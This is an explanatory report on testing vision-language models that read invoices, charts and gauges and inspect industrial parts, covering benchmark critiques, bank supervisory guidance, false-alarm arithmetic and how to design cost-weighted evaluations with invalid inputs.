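FinScore's penalty for wrong selections adds little information. On questions with a single right answer, a model with accuracy *a* makes wrong selections at a rate of 1 − *a*, so its FinScore is *a* × *a*. An accuracy of 90% becomes 81%, and 50% becomes 25%. Squaring lowers the scores without changing their order. In the published results, the same six models rank highest on average score and on FinScore, and only GPT-4o and Doubao, a ByteDance model, swap places.

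RadLE 2.0 scored declining to answer above a confident error, but FinScore gives no credit for declining. A model that selects nothing gets zero for the question, and its share of wrong selections is zero divided by zero. The penalty therefore cannot distinguish a model that declines when unsure from one that guesses and gets the same number of right answers.

The published arithmetic also has problems. For Gemini Flash 2.0, the drop from 51.9 to 20.1 implies that more than 60% of its selections were wrong. But given its results by question type, including 64% correct on single-answer questions, the printed formulas allow at most about 50%. The formula for questions with several right answers divides correct selections by the total number of options, so a model that picked exactly the two right options out of four would get half marks. Luo and colleagues may have used different formulas from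 those they printed. Their results by question type do not depend on FinScore and are easier to interpret.

They also report that the models' average scores varied by less than one percentage point between runs. Across 11,000 questions, an average would be steady even if many individual answers changed. The images were also high quality, and the researchers acknowledge that the result may not apply to noisy or distorted ones.

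### Totals, ledgers and second readings

Most of the methods finance uses to catch wrong numbers are much older than AI. Luo and colleagues consulted six finance professionals. One of them, a hedge fund researcher, described comparing several sources and verifying data independently. Software can do much of this checking automatically for invoices and statements, but each check misses some errors.

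The simplest check is arithmetic. The lines of an invoice should add up to the subtotal, and the subtotal plus tax should equal the total. If a model reads "$7,250.00" as the total when the lines add up to $1,250.00, the software can stop the payment. This check misses errors outside the sum, such as in the payee, due date, currency or account number. Software can check an international bank account number (IBAN) separately, because its two check digits expose any single wrong digit and let through only about one in 97 random wrong numbers.

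The arithmetic check also fails if the model makes the numbers agree. Suppose a supplier's invoice lists items at $420, $310 and $420, which add up to $1,150, but shows a total of $1,250. The company should query the extra $100. A vision-language model has learned from many invoices whose lines add up, and the total is already in its input when it writes the first item. If it writes $520 instead of $420 for that item, the output shows no sign of the discrepancy, so the invoice passes the check and the company overpays.

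A model is more likely to change figures to make an invoice add up if it is told to return a "valid" or "corrected" invoice. A safer system has the model copy the invoice exactly and leaves the arithmetic to ordinary software. It can also show the model the line items and the total in separate images, so that the model cannot adjust one to fit the other. To test for this problem, a company can change one digit in the images of some old invoices so that they no longer add up, and count how often the model reproduces the mismatch.

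Matching an invoice against other records catches many of the errors that arithmetic misses. An accounts department can compare the invoice with the purchase order and delivery record before paying, and a misread amount or supplier will usually fail to match. This check doesn't work for a new supplier's first bill or an employee's taxi receipt if the company has no earlier record. Many companies also allow small differences to avoid querying every rounding error, so a misread digit within the tolerance will pass. A misreading can also match the wrong record, for example if a supplier has open orders for $1,250 and $1,280 and the model reads one amount as the other.

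Comparing the amount a model reads from an invoice with the amount on the purchase order is useful only if the model hasn't already seen the purchase order. If the prompt includes it for context, the model may copy the amount from there when the scan is hard to read, and the two figures will then agree whatever the invoice shows. The purchase order should stay out of the prompt until the model has finished reading the invoice.

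A model's reading of a chart is harder to check than its reading of an invoice or statement, because the values in a chart often have no printed labels and need not sum to a total. The best check is to compare the reading with the table of data behind the chart, but someone who has the table has little need for a model to read the chart.

The third check is a second reading by another system or a person. Suppose two systems each misread 1% of fields and a clerk reviews every disagreement. If their errors are independent, both systems misread the same field once in 10,000 fields, so at most 0.2% of 20-field invoices would contain an undetected error, compared with 18% for one system alone. The clerk would have to review about a third of the invoices, because an error by either system can cause a disagreement.

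Two systems reading the same smudge may well make the same mistake. If half of each system's errors are identical to the other's, both systems give the same wrong value for 0.5% of fields, and about 10% of invoices contain an undetected error. The clerk also has fewer invoices to check, about 18% instead of a third, which could look like an improvement. Two models trained on similar data, or one model run twice, are the most likely to share errors. Traditional OCR is often a better check on a vision-language model because it relies more on the shape of each character and less on what usually comes next.

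A person can also act as a second reader, but only if they read the page before seeing the model's answer. Someone who first sees "$7,250.00" on the screen and then glances at a blurred 1 on the page may accept the 7, much as readers in the chest imaging experiment accepted persuasive wrong diagnoses.

### What US bank supervisors expect

Banks had formal guidance on testing their models long before hospitals had AI drafts. In the United States, the main document was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

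The guidance describes three parts of validation, the process of checking that a model works as intended:

- *Conceptual soundness* concerns the design of the model, including its assumptions, its data and the tests its developers ran.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.
- *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

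A bank should normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents this, the bank should give more attention to the model's limitations and might restrict its use. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code and training data secret. People with enough expertise, independence and influence to force changes should challenge the model throughout its life.

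The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion applies to a vision-language model that reads payslips or bank statements, because such a model is generative. But a bank might feed the income figures that model extracts into a conventional credit model, which is covered. Testing the credit model can include assessing its input data, which gives the bank a reason to check the vision-language model too.

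Banks still have to manage the risks of the excluded systems. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general expectations for risk management and governance still apply, and that the agencies planned to request public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. The OCC and the Federal Reserve now include questions about AI governance and vendors in routine examinations, according to Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September.

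On November 4, 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the agency's examiners, the most detailed federal document on generative systems. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance leaves out (OCC, 2026).

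Examiners may judge a system by how much harm its failure could cause, how much authority it has and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how advanced it is. The OCC gives the example of a simple program that can start payments, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, a model that reads invoices deserves stricter controls if its output triggers payments automatically than if a clerk approves each one.

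The framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it indicates what examiners may ask. The law firm writes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A bank that tracked only the average ANLS of its document reader would be monitoring average performance but could easily miss a $6,000 error, which lowers the score for that field by just 0.11.

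## Defect detection and gauge reading in industrial inspection

Rare errors matter in factories too, because the purpose of inspection is to find the few defective parts among a great many sound ones. Companies are trying vision-language models for detecting defective parts and for reading instruments such as pressure gauges. In both tasks, a wrong answer is usually a silent error, such as when a cracked part is packed or an abnormal pressure is logged as normal.

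### Seven kinds of question about a part

*MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the first large test of vision-language models on industrial defects. It has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 photographs, covering 38 kinds of product and 244 kinds of defect. GPT-4V wrote the questions from images with the defects highlighted, and 26 people spent more than 200 hours checking them. The model being tested normally also gets a photograph of a defect-free part for comparison.

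Only one of the seven question types asks whether the part has a defect. Four ask about the defect's type, location, appearance and likely effect, and two ask about the product itself.

| | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defect? | 68.6% | 50.0% | 95.2% |
| Type of defect | 65.8% | 38.8% | 75.0% |
| Location | 55.6% | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| Appearance | 73.2% | 58.2% | 83.3% |
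| Likely effect | 83.4% | 73.1% | 94.2% |
| What the product is | 95.0% | 73.6% | 86.1% |
| Details of the product | 82.8% | 71.0% | 80.4% |
| Average | 74.9% | 58.7% | 86.7% |

GPT-4o, the best model, scored 12 points below the experts on average but 27 points below them on whether there was a defect. Questions about recognising products narrowed the average gap, but a factory rarely needs a model to identify the products it makes. The human scores are rough, since three experts and five other people answered a sample of only 177 questions.

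LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 59%, about twice what guessing would give, but it was no better than a coin toss at detecting defects. It still chose the right effect of a defect 73% of the time. Those questions assume there is a defect, so a model can pick a plausible effect without having seen the defect.

### Results from 2026

Newer models do better on similar questions. For *RobustMAD*, Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote harder questions about 410 images from two of the collections that MMAD uses. They mainly tested small models that can run on a device in the factory, which many companies prefer because sending images to an outside service is a privacy risk. They included GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash for reference.

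| Multiple-choice accuracy | All questions | Defect questions | Defect questions on cables and electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.8% | 86.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.3% | 76.6% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.3% | 74.2% | 70.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 63.4% | 55.0% | 42.5% |

An average can still hide the same weakness. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.8%, but it was wrong on about a quarter of the questions relevant to a circuit-board maker. These figures do not show how much models have improved since MMAD, because the defect questions here also cover location and explanation.

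Providing a photograph of a defect-free part for comparison helped some models and hurt others. It raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on defect questions by 8.3 points but lowered the larger Qwen3-VL-8B's by 2.2 points. The study did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do considerably better.

### When one part in a thousand is defective

None of these scores says how many alarms on a production line would be real. That depends on three numbers: the share of defects the system catches (*s*), the share of sound parts it wrongly flags (*f*) and the base rate of defects (*b*). The share of alarms that are real is

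*sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a system catches 95% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of sound parts. Over a million parts, it would produce the following alarms:

| Defective parts per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (a half-and-half test set) | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
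| 100 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The system's accuracy and balanced accuracy are 95% in every row.

A system whose alarms are 98% false can still be useful. If a person re-examines the 50,900 flagged parts, they check about 5% of production, and 50 defective parts get through instead of 1,000. But if the line scraps flagged parts automatically, it throws away nearly 50,000 good ones. A person who sees 53 false alarms for every real one may also start to approve flagged parts without checking them carefully.

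MMAD scores defect detection by balanced accuracy, which does not show which kind of mistake a model makes. GPT-4o's 68.6% could mean that it caught 99% of defects and passed 38% of sound parts, or that it caught 38% of defects and passed 99% of sound parts. In a million parts with 1,000 defects, the first case would produce about 617,000 false alarms and 10 missed defects, while the second would produce about 10,000 false alarms and more than 600 missed defects.

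### Detectors trained on one product

Conventional detectors let a factory adjust this trade-off. A typical one learns from photographs of defect-free parts and scores each new part by how unusual it looks. PatchCore, for example, stores numerical descriptions of small patches from defect-free parts and measures how far each patch of a new part is from its nearest match. The factory chooses the score that triggers the alarm.

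Suppose the scores of sound and defective parts follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 95% of defective parts and 5% of sound ones, as in the example above. Raising the threshold until it flags only 0.1% of sound parts would cut false alarms from 49,950 to 999. True alarms would fall from 950 to about 580, so more than a third of all alarms would be real, but about 420 defects would get through instead of 50. The better threshold depends on the part, because a missed defect matters more in a brake component than in a bottle cap.

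Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a defective part gets a higher score than a sound one. The detector in this example has an AUROC of 99% at either threshold, but AUROC also does not measure how many alarms would be real.

A vision-language model that answers yes or no also has a threshold, but the factory did not choose it. To set its own, the factory could ask the model for a rating from 0 to 100, or use the probability of the word "yes" if that is available. It would then have to check whether these scores separate defective parts from sound ones well enough at very low false-alarm rates. If the model gives thousands of sound parts the same rating, any threshold will flag either all of them or none.

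Adding a conventional detector's output to a vision-language model's input can make the model less accurate. Jiang and colleagues gave InternVL2-40B images on which a conventional detector had marked suspicious areas. The model's score for deciding whether a part was defective, 63.8% without the marks, fell by 4 to 13 points, depending on the detector and the style of marking. The detectors also mark areas on sound parts, and the model tended to treat the marks as evidence of a defect. When the researchers instead drew boxes around the true defects, the score rose by only 10 points, to about 74%. It is safer to let the conventional detector decide which parts to reject and use the vision-language model only to describe them.

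A conventional detector needs photographs of sound parts, and the factory has to retrain it when the product changes. According to Jiang and colleagues, detectors trained on physical damage also struggle with logical defects, which could include a pack with the right items in the wrong compartments. A vision-language model can inspect a new product from the first day using written instructions, which the factory can change in a minute. Some newer detectors based on CLIP also work without photographs of the product, though they don't write answers.

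### From 30% to 93% on gauges

To read a gauge, a model has to find the needle, work out what each mark on the scale is worth and turn the needle's position into a number. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, tested 18 models on MeasureBench, a set of 1,272 real photographs and 1,170 computer-generated images of instruments. An answer counted as right if the number fell within an accepted range and the unit was correct.

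Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, reading 30.2% of the real photographs correctly. It gave the right unit 96.2% of the time. It read 80.2% of digital displays correctly, but only 31.5% of dials and 21.9% of straight scales such as rulers.

Some of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's wrong readings came from a default answer. It answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clock photographs, probably because clocks in advertisements usually show that time. Gemini 2.5 Pro got full credit on one measuring cylinder by luck, because it misjudged the spacing of the marks and then made a second mistake that cancelled out the first.

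Software built only to read gauges did worse on these unfamiliar photographs. Two such systems worked on their own test images but read only 11.9% and 4.2% of values correctly on MeasureBench's real dials. Like specialised defect detectors, specialised gauge readers are a strong alternative only on the equipment they were built for.

The newest figures from robot makers are much higher. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google's model of that name read 86% of instruments correctly, and 93% when it could zoom in and run code to measure distances. On the same test, the previous version scored 23% and the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 67%. Boston Dynamics uses Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in its software for analysing inspection images from Spot, its four-legged robot, according to Automation World's *Boston Dynamics and Google Bring Gemini AI to Spot Robot*.

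The rise from 23% to 93% on one test is strong evidence of progress. The two benchmarks are not comparable, though, because Google used its own images and did not publish the margin of error it accepted. A robot that reads 200 gauges a day at 93% accuracy would still misread 14 of them. An error of one mark is often harmless, but not if it puts the reading on the wrong side of a safety limit.

In July 2026, Google released a successor that also reads rulers, thermometers and other straight scales. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it was the most accurate of the models compared on ten types of instrument. The terms in its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), prohibit using it for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. That would exclude reading many of the pressure gauges in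 a chemical plant.

General-purpose models still have trouble with fine readings. In *StateBind*, Mu and Zheng (2026) gave models a photograph and two possible readings, such as 38.70 °C and 38.25 °C, and asked which was right. They then drew both readings on the scale in the photograph and asked again.

| | Numbers only | Both readings drawn on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.3% | 90.9% |
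| Qwen3.8-Max | 73.5% | 90.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo | 66.9% | 75.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. Telling the models what each mark was worth did not help much, and neither did more reasoning. Mu and Zheng conclude that models can often find the needle or liquid level but not the place on the scale where a given number belongs. Doubao fits this explanation well because it located the level to within one mark in 63% of images and the scale in only 24%. Gemini had trouble with both, scoring 47% and 42%.

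The drawings are not yet a practical remedy, because people marked the scales by hand. The researchers' automatic version accepted only 10% of cases, all with candidate readings at least four marks apart, and chose correctly in 92% of them.

### Tilted dials and moving needles

A walking robot rarely photographs a gauge from straight ahead. *State Beyond Appearance* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on computer-generated images of clocks and gauges, varying the camera angle or lighting without moving the needle. Accuracy fell sharply as the view became more tilted or the lighting less normal. It fell less steeply when a model was trained to treat images that differed only in these ways as the same reading. A company with a fixed camera can avoid much of this problem, but a score from straight-on photographs would be a poor guide to a robot's performance.

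Moving needles are even harder to read. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) made 54 videos of three instruments while a machine moved them at set speeds. To pass, a model needed a normalised average error of at most 5% and a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true readings. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.3 Instant failed every configuration. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed only on a straight depth gauge, for some of the movements.

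In several videos, a model read the starting value correctly and then repeated it while the needle climbed. On a control-room screen, the repeated readings would look like a stable process. The average error could stay low despite this fault if the needle moved only a little, so the correlation requirement is useful. The researchers tested simple, steady movements under good lighting, so vibration and glare would probably make the results worse.

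### Small models in blur and poor light

Models on factory devices often process images from moving belts and dim corners. Arunan and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice questions with motion blur on half the images and low light on the other half. The small models' overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 to 2.4 points.

The overall figure again includes easy questions, such as what the object is. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 2.2 points overall but 3.7 on defect questions. GPT-5 Nano lost 2.6 points overall and 6.6 when it had to compare a part with a defect-free one. Blur removes fine details, such as hairline cracks, first. A few points matter on a production line. If poor light raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%, a line making a million parts would get about 30,000 more false alarms.

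*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared two compact models on everyday photographs. It tested SmolVLM2, which has 500 million parameters, and a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed by storing each parameter in 4 bits. With mild blur, each model got 3 wrong out of 100 images that both had originally got right, which is too few errors to show whether one handles blur better than the other. Neither this study nor RobustMAD tested camera noise, which is common in dim light.

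The two models differed much more when the question contained a false claim. Erol asked whether a plainly visible object was absent. On one set of photographs, SmolVLM2 wrongly agreed every time, while Qwen agreed 14% of the time. On the same set, SmolVLM2 had scored 92.2% for its captions and Qwen 91.0%, under a lenient rule that required only one matching word. A company that compared the caption scores would have thought the models equally good. If it then asked SmolVLM2 "Is the safety guard missing?", the model might raise an alarm at every machine. If it asked "Is the part free of defects?", the model might pass every part.

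### Labels that name something absent

Factories contain many signs and labels, and a model may answer from this text rather than from the object itself. For example, it could report a fire extinguisher because a sign says "fire extinguisher" above an empty bracket, or count four screws in a carton printed "4 screws" that holds three. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, studied such misleading cues in 40 open models. They pasted the name of an absent object onto a photograph and measured how often each model answered incorrectly. They then subtracted the model's error rate when the pasted word named an object that was present. The difference is the model's *reliance* on that cue.

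A model's reliance on pasted words predicted how easily real handwritten stickers would mislead it. The rank correlation was 0.93 (1 would mean the same order) across nine models that the researchers had not used to design the measure. Reliance on text did little to predict reliance on the surrounding scene, so a model that resisted one cue could still be misled by another.

For a single cue, their estimate of a model's error in a new setting is

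error on ordinary questions + reliance × share of questions where the cue misleads.

Suppose Model A has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 30 points, meaning its error rises by 30 points when a label is misleading. Model B has an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 5 points. If labels are misleading in 10% of cases, the expected error is 8% for A and 10.5% for B. If they are misleading in 40% of cases, it is 17% for A and 12% for B. The better choice switches from A to B at 20%, so no single ranking can be right for every factory.

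The object test POPE did not reliably identify the best model in such settings. When most questions asked about objects that the scene suggested but did not contain, the model with the lowest POPE error was 3 to 21 points behind the best model. In preregistered tests, the researchers' own method cut the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on two collections of photographs, but brought no such improvement on a third. The method also needs 650 to 1,200 labelled images from the new setting.

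When pasted text denied that a visible object was there, choosing the most confident model led to an error rate more than 40 points above the best model's. An inspection team can test whether text misleads a model by removing the extinguisher or a screw and leaving the label in place. If the label is irrelevant to the task, the software can crop it out before the model sees the image.

### Whether to trust the written explanation

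Unlike a conventional detector, which can highlight an area, a vision-language model can write that a wire has frayed near the connector and might short-circuit. Such a note saves an inspector time if it is correct. On MMAD, GPT-4o chose the correct location of a defect only 55.6% of the time, so its notes could often send the inspector to the wrong place.

Background knowledge can make a model's inspection note sound better without improving its ability to detect defects. When Jiang and colleagues gave InternVL2-76B written descriptions of each product's normal appearance and typical defects, its score for naming the type of defect rose by 17 points, but its score for deciding whether a defect was present fell by 1.6.

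A model's explanation can also depend on the wording of the question rather than the condition of the part. In an example from Arunan and colleagues, a small model correctly described exposed, frayed copper wires when asked whether a cable had any defects. When asked to "confirm that there are no major defects", it described the same cable as having intact insulation and no visible damage. The researchers do not report how often this happens. They also found that models invented a voltage rating for a medicine capsule and a diameter for a bottle cap that was not there.

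As with radiology drafts, a missed defect is harder to catch than an invented one. In inspection, the part has usually left the line before anyone could compare it with the model's description.

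## Designing an evaluation for one particular deployment

An organisation can estimate how many such errors would get past its checks only by testing the model on the organisation's own work. A practical order is to list the errors that matter, estimate how much harm each would do, and then test the model on the organisation's own inputs and on some invalid ones. The next steps are to repeat the test with the people who review the output, run the system in shadow deployment, and keep monitoring and retesting it once it is live. The first two steps need no AI, and they determine how large the rest of the test has to be.

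### Listing and grading the errors

The people who use the model's output should list the errors to test for, because they know which decisions depend on that output. For each item the model reports, they can ask what would happen if it were wrong, missing or invented. Published lists are a starting point. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides medical hallucinations into seven categories, including outdated facts, invented citations and unsafe recommendations. These categories were designed for text, and most are too broad for a hospital that needs to know how often a report names the wrong side of the body.

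A narrower list of errors can be more useful. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, the models summarised reports on operations to remove blood clots after a stroke. Errors about the side of the affected vessel made up 45% of the hallucinations, and errors about which vessel the operation had reopened made up another 31%. A hospital with the same task would list these two errors separately.

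The next step is to grade each error by the harm it could do. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) offers a model, with a classification of errors, an experimental structure for comparing successive versions of a system, and a separate assessment of the harm errors could do to patients. The researchers work at Tortus AI, a London company, and designed the framework around their own software for writing clinical documents. Because it covers text, an organisation that works with images has to add errors of perception, such as a missed fracture or a misread digit, but grading harm separately from the kind of error works just as well for these.

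An invented three-level scale might look like this:

| | Radiology report | Invoice | Inspected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Misspelt body part | Wrong spending category | Wrong name for a scratch |
| Moderate | Unnecessary follow-up scan | Late payment | Sound part scrapped |
| Severe | Missed collapsed lung | Payment to the wrong account | Cracked brake part shipped |

Evaluators should report the number of errors at each level of severity, because an average can hide the severe ones. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 emergency visits by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models were liable to invent information and leave out relevant facts, but the errors had a low potential for harm on average. That average could be low even if one error in fifty were dangerous.

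### From error rates to expected cost

For each kind of error, the organisation needs four numbers: how many cases the system handles, how often it makes the error, what share of those errors nobody catches, and how much an uncaught one costs. The total is

expected cost = Σ (volume × error rate × share not caught × cost per uncaught error),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the kinds of error.

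A hypothetical company uses a vision-language model to process a million documents a year. The model assigns each one a label, such as a spending category, and reads the amount. Clerks catch half of the wrong labels and 60% of the wrong amounts.

| | Errors | Not caught | Cost of each | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, labels | 20,000 (2%) | 10,000 | $1 | $10,000 |
| Model A, amounts | 1,000 (0.1%) | 400 | $400 | $160,000 |
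| Model B, labels | 10,000 (1%) | 5,000 | $1 | $5,000 |
| Model B, amounts | 3,000 (0.3%) | 1,200 | $400 | $480,000 |

Model B makes 13,000 errors and Model A makes 21,000, but B's errors cost $485,000 in total and A's cost $170,000. A test that counted all errors equally would favour B, even though its errors cost nearly three times as much.

The prices can be rough. With these error rates, A is cheaper whenever an uncaught wrong amount costs more than $6.25, so A is the choice whether the true figure is $200 or $600. The catch rate could matter more, because B would cost about the same as A if clerks caught 86% of B's wrong amounts instead of 60%.

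Expected cost is a poor measure of rare, severe errors. A company can absorb 400 errors of $400 each more easily than a single error of $160,000, although the expected cost is the same. A hospital may also be unwilling to put a price on a missed cancer. It can instead set a maximum rate for that error and compare costs only among the systems that stay within it. Penalty points, like those in RadLE, can also weight errors differently without using money.

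### Allowing "unknown" as an answer

The list of permitted outputs should include "unknown", because otherwise a model that can't read an amount has to guess. Microsoft's *Teaching a Vision Model to See Like a Human Annotator* (2026) describes a system that uses GPT-4.1 to tag pictures for a searchable catalogue. The engineers gave each field a fixed list of values, and their software replaces anything not on the list with "unknown". They track how often each field comes back as unknown, since a high rate suggests the model has trouble seeing something. Fixed lists also make scoring simple, because most answers are plainly right or wrong.

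A fixed list does not stop a model from choosing the wrong value from it. The system's final check deletes any object that the model has marked as not visible. The engineers say this check caught the last 5–10% of cases, in which background information had misled the model. But it would keep an invented sword if the model marked it as visible. The team measured the improvement in search results, not the error rate, and a wrong tag in a picture catalogue does little harm.

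Unknowns cost money too, because somebody has to deal with them. Suppose Model B answered "unknown" for 2% of amounts, including 2,000 of the 3,000 it would otherwise get wrong. At $3 of a clerk's time each, the 20,000 unknowns would cost $60,000. The remaining 1,000 wrong amounts would cost $160,000, and B's total would fall from $485,000 to $225,000, which is still more than Model A's.

### Sampling the organisation's own inputs

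The test cases should be a random sample of the organisation's recent work, including crooked scans and unusual layouts. A random sample reflects the actual base rate of defects or diseases, which matters for estimating false alarms. Experts should record the right answers before they see the model's.

The number of test cases needed depends on how rare the important errors are. In a test of 1,000 documents, the company in the example would expect to find about 20 wrong labels from Model A and 10 from Model B, but only one wrong amount from A and three from B. The difference in wrong amounts, which accounts for nearly all the difference in cost, would be too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about 8,000 documents per model.

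Finding no errors at all is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives a 95% upper bound of about

3 ÷ *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A single error raises the bound by more than half.

| Cases checked | Upper bound with no errors | Upper bound with one error |
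|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

To show that an error happens less than once in 10,000 cases, an organisation needs about 30,000 cases without that error. Finding no errors in 300 X-rays cannot rule out an error rate of one in 100.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose 30,000 invoices come from 300 suppliers, and the model reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The test then contains only 300 independent cases. If the model makes no errors, the company can conclude that it fails on fewer than about 1% of suppliers' layouts, and one of those could belong to the company's largest supplier.

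### Looking where errors are likely

Targeted sampling finds rare errors with much less work than random sampling. Suppose 5% of the company's documents are faint or handwritten, and these contain 80% of Model A's wrong amounts. The company would expect to find about 16 wrong amounts in 1,000 of these documents, compared with one in a random sample of the same size. Sixteen examples are enough to show what tends to go wrong, such as a 1 read as a 7.

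The 1.6% error rate on faint documents is not the overall rate. To estimate that, the company has to weight each group by its share of the work:

(5% × 1.6%) + (95% × 0.02%) ≈ 0.1%.

The second term needs its own random sample of ordinary documents, because targeted sampling cannot rule out errors in places where nobody thought to look. If the company checked 1,000 ordinary documents and found no errors, their true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, three times Model A's actual overall rate.

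An organisation also cannot estimate a hallucination rate from cases chosen because a model failed on them. The medical study with seven categories of hallucination used 131 prompts that had made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate every time. These prompts are useful for checking whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but the 100% failure rate does not measure how often ordinary questions cause hallucinations.

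### Adding inputs that have no right answer

A sample of normal work contains few blank, misrouted or unreadable images, so the evaluator has to add some. The test set should include wrong images of the right type, which are the hardest to detect, and some valid images, so that a model cannot get a perfect score by declining everything. Swapping images can also show whether the model's answers depend on what the images show.

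Even rare invalid inputs can be expensive. If one document in 1,000 at the invented company is the wrong file, the model reads an amount from 90% of these, and clerks catch half of those errors, 450 wrong amounts get through. At $400 each, they cost $180,000, more than all of Model A's other errors combined. Matching invoices against purchase orders would catch many of these errors, so the test should include that check.

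The Ghost-100 test, described in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), could serve as a template. It has 800 computer-generated images in which the thing the question asks about is missing or unreadable. Some show badges with a blurred, nonsensical or blank name, or clocks with no readable time, so any name or time the model gives is invented. Others show scenes that suggest an absent object, such as a speaker at a podium without a microphone.

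An automated check found that only 717 of the 800 images met the design rules. In two of the eight categories, more than a fifth of the images failed. Some digital displays, for example, can accidentally show part of a time. A person should confirm that each input meant to be invalid really is before anyone counts an answer to it as a hallucination.

The team also asked about each image in five ways, from a mild question to a demand for an answer "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated on 23% of the images with the mildest wording and 42% with the strongest. The small Gemma-4-E4B peaked at 13.5% with the middle wording and fell almost to zero with the strongest. However, the prompts differed in content as well as tone. For badges and clocks, the mildest version asked only whether the name or time was visible, and the strongest version for objects told the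 model to answer "present" unless it was certain the object was absent. A company should test with the exact prompt it will use in live work, because wording can have effects this large.

### How often, and how elaborately

Jiang, Hong and colleagues measured both how often nine open models hallucinated and how far they went. A set of rules counted the hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for a false claim with several invented details. Four of the nine show the range:

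| | Answers with a hallucination | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.1% | 1.23 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.4% | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 2.27 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 52.2% | 3.08 |

Gemma hallucinated least often, but InternVL2.5 had the lowest average rating. The researchers conclude that a single measure cannot rank models consistently. Their results support this only weakly, because the other seven models rank in the same order on both measures. The paper's text gives InternVL2.5 a hallucination rate of 3.42% in one place, so even the swap between Gemma and InternVL2.5 is uncertain.

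The two rankings are so similar partly because the average rating includes refusals. A model that hallucinates more often will have a higher average even if its inventions are no more elaborate. To separate frequency from elaborateness, an evaluator should average the ratings of the hallucinated answers only.

A hallucination can be elaborate without being harmful. On this scale, a plain wrong time scores 4, and an invented candle with a colour and a position scores 5. Extra detail could still increase the expected harm by making false claims more convincing, so that reviewers catch fewer of them.

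### Automated judges

The results for InternVL2.5 also show how an automated judge can go wrong. Any hallucination should get at least a 3 on the scale. If 14.4% of the model's answers were hallucinations, its average rating would be at least 1.29, but it was 1.13. Unless the published rate is wrong, GPT-4o-mini must have given a 1 or 2 to more than half of the answers that the rules counted as hallucinations.

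GPT-4o-mini rated the answers without seeing the images, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare its ratings with people's. Rating without the image can work on Ghost-100 because almost any definite answer there is wrong, but on ordinary inputs the judge would need the correct answer for comparison.

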